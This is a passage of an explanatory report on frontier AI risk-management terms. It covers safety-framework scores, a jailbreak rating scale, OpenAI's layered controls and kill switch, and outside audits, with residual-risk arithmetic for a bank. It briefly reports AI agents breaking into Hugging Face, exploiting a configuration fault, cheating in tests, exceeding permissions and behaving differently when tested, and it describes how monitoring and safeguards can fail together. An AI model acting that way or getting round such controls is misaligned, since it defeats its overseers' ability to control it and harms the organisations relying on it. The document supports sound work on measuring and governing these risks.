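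A threshold also needs a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do. If the capability threshold is 1 per cent and a developer thinks real attackers might do three times as well as its testers, it should act when the test result reaches about 0.3 per cent. This margin covers only errors in measuring the model, so a wrong guess about the number of attackers would need a separate margin.

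Which models such rules cover depends on the meaning of "frontier AI", another contested term. It is narrower than "general-purpose AI", which Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report 2026 defines as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and so can perform a variety of tasks. That definition includes many models too weak to cause concern. Koessler and colleagues use a British government definition, under which a frontier system must match or exceed the most advanced models. An earlier version said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the standard rises as models improve, so a model can drop out of the category while remaining just as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues named GPT-4 as a frontier system in 2024, but it would no longer be called one in late 2026. A bank still using it would need to know whether its supplier's safety policy still applied.

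### Scoring twelve developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured 12 developer policies against the process that Campos and colleagues had proposed. Researchers at SaferAI published it in December 2025 and later revised it. They turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each policy on every criterion from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). Two researchers shared the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the policy and suggested improvements.

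The last column below is a recalculation that leaves out governance.

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% | 16% |
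| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54 per cent. The ranking is less reliable than the overall level of scores, since Anthropic leads only because of its governance score and G42 drops from third to fifth when governance is excluded.

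The results for risk tolerance matter most for a shared vocabulary. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI specified an amount of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI also gave amounts but no acceptable probability. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. No developer scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass refusals below 1 per cent. None showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would together keep residual risk within a stated tolerance.

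These scores are low partly because of the standard used. SaferAI's researchers scored other organisations against a process that SaferAI had designed, and Campos and colleagues had themselves said that nobody could yet connect capabilities to risk rigorously. A developer that gave no number may have been careless or unwilling to invent one.

The governance scores are harder to excuse, because any large company knows how to appoint a chief risk officer or involve its internal auditors, and banks do both. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 policies scored zero for internal audit.

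SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they scored what the policies promised, and that a company may do more or less. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its policy called for. The researchers also acknowledge that the scores reflect whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a developer could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, a difference it attributes to its narrower focus on written commitments. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

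Some companies' scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and the February 2026 rewrite could raise some scores and lower others.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise of "fewer than 1 per cent" than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so the law may discourage the measurable commitments that SaferAI wants, unless regulators or customers also demand them.

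### What remains unsettled

By early 2026 many of the people doing this work were collaborating. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' policies with formal standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), written by a larger group, then listed unanswered questions. Its contributors included Tse of Concordia AI, and Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI, who had also contributed to the Campos framework and the scoring. Because of this overlap, consistent use of a term across these documents is weak evidence that the wider field agrees.

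Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems by what is missing, because each kind needs a different response.

| Kind of problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of scientific or technical consensus | Experts don't agree on the answer | How to tell whether safety training will survive further training by an attacker |
| Conflict with established risk management | The older methods don't fit frontier AI, or AI practice departs from them | Where one company's responsibility ends when others adapt and resell its model |
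| Poor implementation | People broadly agree what to do but don't do it well | Taking account of foreseeable misuse when planning |

The last two examples are theirs. The first applies their category to a difficulty that Tse and colleagues describe.

A shared vocabulary would help with some of these problems more than others. Better definitions would help when several companies are involved, since a developer, a software supplier and a bank could at least agree on who assesses which part. They would do little to establish how durable safety training is, which requires experiments. Guide 51 has covered foreseeable misuse for years, so the main obstacle there is that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

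Ziosi and colleagues find the sharpest conflict in how older industries and AI developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Older industries compare residual risk with a fixed criterion, while developers increasingly consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, and each developer uses its own baseline. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. A railway can compare a new signalling system with the accident record of the old one, but an AI developer that compares its model with a competitor's may have no accident record for either. Matching the competitor's model also does not improve safety if that model is already too dangerous.

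Capability thresholds also leave out harms that don't show up in capability tests. Ziosi and colleagues give violations of fundamental rights as an example. A credit-scoring system can discriminate without being unusually capable, so no capability threshold would flag it.

They had to choose between the two traditions' meanings of "risk". They follow the steps in ISO 31000 but take most of the content from Guide 51, because ISO 31000 covers opportunities as well as losses and they consider protecting human life the main purpose of safety work on frontier AI. They also write "risk mitigation" instead of ISO 31000's "risk treatment", to exclude options that don't reduce harm, such as transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it.

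Under Ziosi and colleagues' wording, the factory's insurance doesn't count as mitigation, because it prevented no fires. With the shut-off in place, fires still cost 100,000 a year on average, of which the firm bore 60,000 and its neighbours 40,000. Insurance cut the firm's share to 10,000 by passing 50,000 to the insurer, but the total residual risk stayed at 100,000. Ziosi and colleagues also exclude acceptance from mitigation. Under ISO's wording, a developer could knowingly keep a risk, change nothing and still record the risk as treated. They instead make acceptance a decision that someone takes after comparing the risk with the criteria.

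Their choice suits the public and the regulator better than it suits the bank's finance director, who has good reason to want to know how much of a loss insurance would cover. The bank can record that figure too, as long as it doesn't call the figure residual risk.

The paper does not apply its choice consistently. In one place it describes Guide 51 as concerned with harm "to people", although Guide 51 also includes property and the environment, so a reader might wrongly conclude that emptied bank accounts don't count as harm. It also refers readers to ISO 31073 for definitions of its risk-management terms. That standard defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, and treatment can include insurance.

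## Common ratings, audits and a wider meaning of deployment, 2026

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, proposed the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The scale covers something much narrower than residual risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

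The scale covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that produced advice on biological weapons would get no rating. Cyber misuse was a natural place to start because every member company's safety framework already lists it as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

Even "jailbreak" has more than one definition. Microsoft defines it as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, defines it in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints". A failed attempt counts under the second definition but not the first. If the bank asked two suppliers how many jailbreaks they had recorded last month, one might count all attempts and the other only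 successes.

### Four scores for one jailbreak

Assessors give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
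| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Assessors add the severity and likelihood results to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets a minimum and a maximum for the rest.

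Suppose jailbreak A scores 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 1 for ease of discovery. The first two scores add up to a severity of 3 and the last two to a likelihood of 4, for a total of 7 out of 12. Jailbreak B scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, for a total of 9. But B gives an attacker nothing new, so the ceiling has to keep its rating below A's. A rating also needs a date, because it can change even when the model and the jailbreak don't. If someone posts jailbreak A on a public forum, for example, its ease of discovery rises from 1 to 3 and its total from 7 to 9.

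"Severity" and "likelihood" also have different meanings in the Forum's scale than in Guide 51. In the Forum's scale, severity describes what the model can do for an attacker, and likelihood describes how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. These ratings don't estimate the damage or how many people will try the jailbreak. A bank can't copy "critical" from a jailbreak report into the severity column of its risk register, because that column is about losses.

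On the capability-gain scale, a score of 0 is defined relative to other tools, while a score of 3 is defined relative to the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model could therefore fit both. The sensible score is 0, since the attacker could do as well with other tools, but the final version should state this.

### Comparison with software flaws

The closest model for the Forum's scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic CVSS score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs special privileges or a user's help, and how much it would compromise data and services. It doesn't depend on what other flaws attackers could use instead, so a flaw that scores 9.8 this year will still score 9.8 in two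 years under the same version, unless someone corrects the original assessment.

The Forum's capability-gain score can fall even if the jailbreak stays the same. Suppose a jailbroken model completes 40 per cent of a set of test attacks in 2026, when the best freely available alternative completes 10 per cent. If the best alternative also completes 40 per cent by 2028, the capability gain falls to 0. If a developer's average rating fell over those two years, the bank could not tell from the rating alone whether the developer's safeguards had improved or criminals had acquired better tools. It would also need both percentages for each year.

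A moving baseline helps a team decide which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing new achieves little. It is less useful for judging harm to victims. Tom's Hardware gives the example of knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic, which criminals can already pay someone to do. A jailbreak that helped with this might score 0 for capability gain even if the attack took a bank's website offline. The Forum accepts that a jailbreak scoring 0 can still be harmful, and leaves such cases to ordinary security practice and platform rules.

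CVSS also lets a company adjust a score for its own environment, for example if the flawed server has no internet connection. None of the Forum's four scores describes the customer's environment. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares CVSS with two other tools that security teams use, EPSS and SSVC. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps a team decide how urgently to act. The Forum combines severity and probability in one rating.

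The Forum's proposal closely resembles a draft that Anthropic worked on with partners in its Glasswing programme and published on 30 June 2026. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company was involved in the new scale.

Other organisations measure the same safeguards in different ways. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, scores jailbreaks out of 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of vendors affected counts for 25 per cent of the score, the share of models for 15 per cent, the share of subjects the jailbreak works on for 30 per cent, and the fidelity of the answers for 30 per cent. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80 per cent fidelity, scores 6.95. The formula doesn't measure whether the attacker gains anything new, so the Forum could give the same jailbreak a 0 for capability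 gain.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* rates models by what it costs to break them. Its testers spent $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tested, and $24 for cyber alone. They found no general attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000. A price is easy to understand and doesn't depend on what rival models can do. But it describes only the model's weakest point, while the Forum rates each jailbreak separately. A buyer could reasonably want both ratings.

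### Training and internal use as deployment contexts

These scales all deal with people trying to misuse a model. After OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers and governments paid more attention to what a model might do before it has any customers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation. This proposal partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI researchers wrote safety cases only for the release decision. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases.

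Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute made a similar point in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warning that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The institute wants to help developers agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

On 18 November OpenAI described four layers of protection, which it uses through research, internal deployment and external deployment:

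- the model's own alignment
- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach
- blocking safeguards, such as classifiers (separate AI systems that judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones)
- monitoring and response, in which software looks for abnormal behaviour and people investigate it.

The emphasis changes from stage to stage, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

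| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls during research. The model has not finished the safety training and reviews it needs for release. Researchers sometimes run it on a larger scale than customers do, such as when they set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. And during training, the model takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. A model can therefore be more dangerous in the laboratory than after release, even though far fewer people have access to it there.

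The layers are most useful if they fail independently. Suppose each of the four misses one harmful action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four. If a single configuration fault disables two of them, one in 100 gets past the other two. After an agent exploited such a fault in September, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that do not depend on each other.

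OpenAI also built a system called the Control Room, which can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, so researchers don't have to build an off-switch into each program. But an agent that takes two actions a second could still take 70 more before it stops, so the delay is part of the residual risk. OpenAI says it is working to shorten the delay.

Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. One way it does this is by replaying records of real programming work to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI then applies the same cyber and biological misuse classifiers that it uses for the public. For the most capable models, it adds tests by outside organisations before public release. Afterwards, its investigators can also link suspicious behaviour across several accounts, which a classifier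 that checks a single request might miss.

OpenAI still uses "deployment" only for the second and third stages. But for assessing risk, training also has a deployment context, because it involves particular users, tools, permissions and surroundings. A risk register that starts when the first customer uses the model would omit training, the stage at which OpenAI trusts the model's alignment least.

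"Internal" is ambiguous too. The bank's programmers are internal users to the bank, but part of the developer's external deployment. An assurance report that covers "internal deployment" may therefore contain evidence only about the developer's employees, not the bank's. The bank's register should state whose staff "internal" refers to.

The distinction could soon have legal consequences. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he also proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a trial by ten researchers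 counts as internal deployment, because that would determine when the assessment is due.

### What auditors need in writing

An auditor needs to know which claim to check, what evidence to ask for, what period it covers, and what would count as failure. Developers' policies do not always provide this information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

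Financial auditors also state how much assurance they offer. Reasonable assurance means they have done enough work to give an opinion that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance means they have done less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. The difference would matter to a bank reading a report on an AI model, because "We found no unauthorised actions" is weak evidence from an assessor who spent two days reading documents, and much stronger evidence from one who spent months testing the model and its monitoring logs.

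OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November as part of a new programme of outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI says the programme also supports its promise of independent assessments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

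Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors would miss half of all attempts, a log that shows no attempts is weak evidence that none took place. Safety engineers ask for connected claims like these, which are much easier to check than a general statement that a model is safe.

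According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

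Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Until there are standards, a bank can learn little from the term "embedded assessor", so the report has to list what the assessor could see.

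The UK is trying to professionalise this work. In June 2026 the AI Assurance Consortium began work, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, and supported by DSIT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for different assurance roles, and a map of the information assurance providers need from their clients. A professional certification scheme could follow, probably beginning with AI auditors. techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says the sector employs more than 12,000 people but has no agreed standard of competence.

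Of the three tasks, the information map could do more for a shared vocabulary than another set of definitions would, because it would have to list the documents an auditor can ask for. A bank that had agreed to provide "evidence of residual risk", for example, would soon learn whether the auditor wanted a figure, a test report or a manager's signature. British managers already disagree about whether "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" mean the same thing, and certification would give "audit" a practical meaning.

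*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have NIST, national laboratories and other government agencies set the AI hazard levels that auditors check and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks. The proposal compares its scale with the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, although it describes the risk of a model rather than of a facility. If the agencies followed the nuclear example closely, they would rate a model together with the place where it runs, and the same model could need stronger safeguards in one company than in another.

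### From a system card to a risk register

A bank buying a model usually receives the model's system card, a document in which the developer reports test results and safeguards. But many of the bank's questions are about its own systems, which the developer has never seen.

IBM (2026) drew a similar conclusion for businesses from the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Francesca Rossi, who leads responsible AI at IBM, described safety as mainly "a system and deployment issue" and said failures now tend to happen between components. She warned that human oversight becomes symbolic if reviewers have too much work or too little information. IBM sells AI governance software, so this reading suits its business. The bank's assistant still illustrates the point, because the developer's tests can't reveal that tired reviewers approve the assistant's changes without reading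 them.

Different developers' figures may not be comparable. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers choose their methods partly according to their resources, the abilities they expect a model to have and the deployment context they anticipate. A bank comparing two system cards may therefore be looking at results from different kinds of test.

| In the developer's documents | What the bank can copy | What the bank has to add |
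|---|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Both, as written | Whether it is using that version |
| Capability test result | The result, with the tools, number of attempts and state of the refusals | Whether its own assistant has more or fewer tools |
| Capability level, such as "High" | The label, with the name of the developer's policy | Its own inherent risk, based on data, users and permissions |
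| Safeguards | Those included in the product it is buying | Whether they are switched on and work in its systems |
| Jailbreak rating | The rating, with its date and baseline | How many attackers it faces and what a successful attack would cost |
| Residual risk | The developer's conclusion, as background | Its own estimate, with its own controls |
| Decision to release | The fact that the developer released the model | A decision by its own risk owner |

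The developer may have used the model with safeguards the bank doesn't have. OpenAI, for example, normally requires employees who use its programming tool Codex to have another system, Auto-Review, check potentially dangerous actions. A good safety record inside OpenAI would partly reflect those checks, so the bank could not assume the same results if its programmers worked without an equivalent.

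In this hypothetical calculation of residual risk, the developer supplies only the first figure and the bank supplies the rest. The developer reports in its system card that a model exceeded its permissions in 0.5 per cent of test runs designed to tempt it. The bank gives its assistant 2,000 tasks a day, which would lead to ten violations a day if every task were as tempting as the test. If only one task in 100 is that tempting, the bank should expect 0.1 violations a day. If its controls stop 95 per cent of those, 0.005 a day get through, or about 1.8 a year. At an average cost of $50,000 each, the residual risk is about $91,000 a year.

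Even that figure may not hold outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's evaluations as proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Some models also recognise that they are in a test and reason about what the tester wants. In one OpenAI study, models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The bank can therefore trust a system card's ranking of two models more than the exact failure rate of either, at least when the same developer has tested both in the same way.

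Independent tests help compare models from different developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 model releases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time.

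The bank should copy "within 15 attempts" along with the percentage. A reader who took 2.3 per cent as the success rate of a single attempt, and assumed that each attempt had the same independent chance, would expect 29 per cent after 15 attempts, about thirteen times the measured rate. The tracker's figures for chemical and biological misuse, however, refer to one attempt, so two percentages from the same website can cover different numbers of attempts.

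Work on a more direct link has begun. A white paper on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark includes sections that connect its results to records under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and list a minimum set of documents for auditors. This could save the bank some translation work, but its staff would still have to supply the number of tasks, the permissions and the cost of a failure.

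### Risks missing from the documents

In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He concluded that four filters determine which risks remain in the policies companies write for themselves: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position. A risk may therefore be missing from a system card because of these filters, though a buyer may assume that the developer looked for it and found little.

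Maynard's main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework after 16 months. In May 2026 much the same subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in the company's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Maynard found little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown. He attributes its return to regulators, who had begun to influence which risks the company listed. He calls the difference between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential", and the neglected risks "orphan risks".

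The persuasion case supports Maynard, though published documents can't show why a company made each choice. The filters also don't remove the same risks at every company, since Google DeepMind kept manipulation in its voluntary framework. Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft that Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote with his guidance, and Anthropic is one of the four companies it compares.

Compliance documents can differ from voluntary ones in method as well as in the risks they list. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. These estimates are closer to Guide 51's idea of risk than a capability level is. A bank that read only the system card and the Preparedness Framework could miss the extra risk category and these estimates.

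Maynard proposes redefining risk as a threat to value, where value means anything people or organisations consider important, such as trust or dignity. This resembles ISO 31000's definition, but it also covers things a company never set as objectives. This definition would make it easier to notice that a bank's customer chatbot was pressing people to take out loans they didn't need. It would also make risk harder to measure, since customers may disagree about when helpful advice becomes pressure.

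Audits could make the omission worse, because auditability is one of the filters. An auditor who checks the bank's register against the system card would find every risk the card lists and might report no problems. To catch the missing risk, the auditor would also have to consider how the chatbot could harm the people it talks to. The bank could then add manipulation to the register as a separate entry, with an owner and a note that the developer has supplied no test result.

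## What a shared definition of each term would have to contain

If a developer reports that a model has High cyber capability, the bank can look up what "High" means but may still not know how often the model would succeed against the bank's own software. The report may omit the tools the testers gave the model or the number of tries they allowed. A shared definition therefore has to list the details, or fields, that go with each term. The table gives a minimum set, with invented entries for the bank's coding assistant.

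| Term | Fields | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Task, test conditions, tools, effort spent drawing it out | Writes a working exploit for 20% of test flaws, with refusals off, a code editor and a test server, one try per flaw, after two weeks' work on the prompts |
| Deployment context | Users, permissions, connected systems, foreseeable misuse | 400 programmers, read-only access, the payment system's source code, a thief with a stolen password |
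| Severe harm | Level, victim, time span | Losses above $5 million to the bank or its customers within one week |
| Safeguard | The failure it prevents, evidence that it works | Monitoring to stop people writing exploits with the assistant; it caught 75 of 100 staged attempts |
| Residual risk | Bearer, uncertainty range, accepting party, review date | The bank, which refunds its customers; $100,000 to $4 million a year; the head of technology; 1 March 2027, or sooner if permissions change |

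### Why each field matters

The capability result of 20 per cent is for one try per flaw. Ten tries would raise it to 89 per cent if every try had the same independent chance of success, but the true figure is probably lower because a model that fails on a flaw once may keep failing on it. The record should therefore include the number of tries, as with Gray Swan's figures for prompt injection.

A definition of deployment context has to cover more than the system's purpose. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) describes each use of AI by its purpose, its capability, its user, its subject (the person the AI works on) and its domain. This format was general enough to describe 379 real uses that had led to news reports of incidents. The bank could enter "help programmers", "write code", "programmers", "customers" and "finance". But none of the five fields covers permissions, so the entries would stay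 the same if a manager let the assistant run commands on live systems. Khlaaf's operational design domain also left out permissions.

A definition of severe harm would have to state how much harm counts as severe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe, while California's law can apply the word to 51 deaths. The definition would also have to state who is harmed, which is easier to forget. Chin sorts risks by "reach", which separates harm that stays mostly with the people involved in an activity from harm that spills over to others. The paper puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the first group, although most victims of such a weapon would have had nothing to do with the AI model. Naming the victims in the definition would avoid this problem.

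Chin also has a simple rule for placing capability in the chain from hazard to harm. A model with a dangerous capability is the hazard, the release of a weapon is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. Chin admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective, but a shared rule would at least stop two assessors from recording the same capability differently, one as a hazard and the other as an event.

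A safeguard can be officially in place but have little effect. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a domestic abuser is to attack the same victim again. As a safeguard, officers can raise a score that looks too low. But *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside audit which found that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. A safeguard record with a field for evidence would have to show how often officers changed a score and whether they changed the right ones.

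The definition of residual risk has to include who bears the risk, because one party's share can fall while another's stays the same, as with the factory's insurance. The person who accepts the risk may not be the one who bears it, as when a manager accepts a risk to customers. The definition also needs a review date, because the estimate depends on a particular model, a set of permissions and a guess about attackers, all of which can change.

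### One model in two settings

Suppose the developer also offers the same model to the public. Assessors can estimate the residual risk in each setting by multiplying four quantities: harmful attempts per year, the chance that the model succeeds, the chance that the safeguards fail, and the average loss. The numbers below are invented.

| | Bank's assistant | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per year | 4 | 200,000 |
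| Chance that the model succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 5% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.04 | 400 |
| Average loss per attack | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Residual risk per year | $400,000 | $20 million |

The capability result is the same for both, but the public service has 50 times the residual risk, even though its safeguards are better. Per attempt, the bank's use is riskier, with an expected loss of $100,000 compared with $100 on the public service. Either use can therefore be correctly described as riskier, depending on the unit.

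The losses also fall on different parties. The bank pays for thefts from its own customers, so its risk owner can accept the $400,000 loss. The $20 million loss from the public service would fall on hundreds of businesses that may never have used the model. Nobody at the bank can accept that loss for them, and they have no say in the developer's decision.

The calculation assumes that the 20 per cent success rate holds in both settings. The rate may be higher at the bank, because the bank's assistant can read the payment system's source code, which makes flaws easier to find. If the rate were twice as high, the bank's residual risk would double to $800,000.

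Whether refusals were on during testing matters just as much. Suppose the public service has two safeguards, refusal training and account monitoring, and each independently fails one time in ten. Both then fail together 1 per cent of the time, which is the figure in the table. If the testers had left refusals on, they would have measured a success rate of 2 per cent instead of 20. An assessor who multiplied that rate by the 1 per cent would count the refusals twice and report $2 million a year, a tenth of the right figure.

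An average can also hide bad years. The public service might have 400 successful attacks every year. Or it might have none for nine years, then 4,000 in the tenth because someone publishes a jailbreak and the safeguards fail 10 per cent of the time. The average is $20 million a year in both cases, but the bad year costs $200 million. If severe harm means more than $100 million in a year, only the second pattern includes severe harm. If it means more than $100 million in a single incident, the bad year qualifies only if the 4,000 attacks count as one incident because they used the same jailbreak.

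### Safeguards that fail together

The bank's 5 per cent combines the miss rates of two safeguards. Monitoring misses 25 per cent of harmful attempts, and a rule that a second employee must approve changes to the payment system misses 20 per cent. If the failures are unrelated, 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 per cent of harmful attempts get past both.

Now suppose that in one attempt in ten the thief has stolen an administrator's account and can switch off both. In the other nine, monitoring misses one attempt in six and the approval rule misses one in nine. Each safeguard still has the same overall failure rate as before:

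- monitoring: 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 25 per cent
- approval: 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20 per cent
- both together: 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 × 1/9 = 11.7 per cent.

The bank's residual risk is therefore about $933,000 a year instead of $400,000. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because both would perform as the bank expected. The bank would have to test them together, or list what each one depends on and look for shared dependencies. A safeguard's record should include what it depends on.

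The bank can calculate an upper limit on the residual risk even without knowing about the administrator's account. The two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so the joint failure rate is at most 20 per cent and the residual risk is at most $1.6 million, if the other numbers are right. Those numbers are uncertain too. The residual risk is $100,000 with one attempt a year and unrelated failures, and $4 million with ten attempts and the worst overlap. The bank records this range, but the range doesn't reflect that a thief with an administrator's account would probably steal more than the average $10 million.

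### What the machine-readable vocabularies cover

If the developer and the bank recorded these fields in the same format, software could join their records and find the gaps. Three related projects offer parts of such a format.

Golpayegani and colleagues based the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) on the EU's AI Act and ISO's risk standards. It has 56 classes, or kinds of thing, and 61 relations between them. One half describes an AI system and its use, the other describes risk, and a relation called "has risk" connects them.

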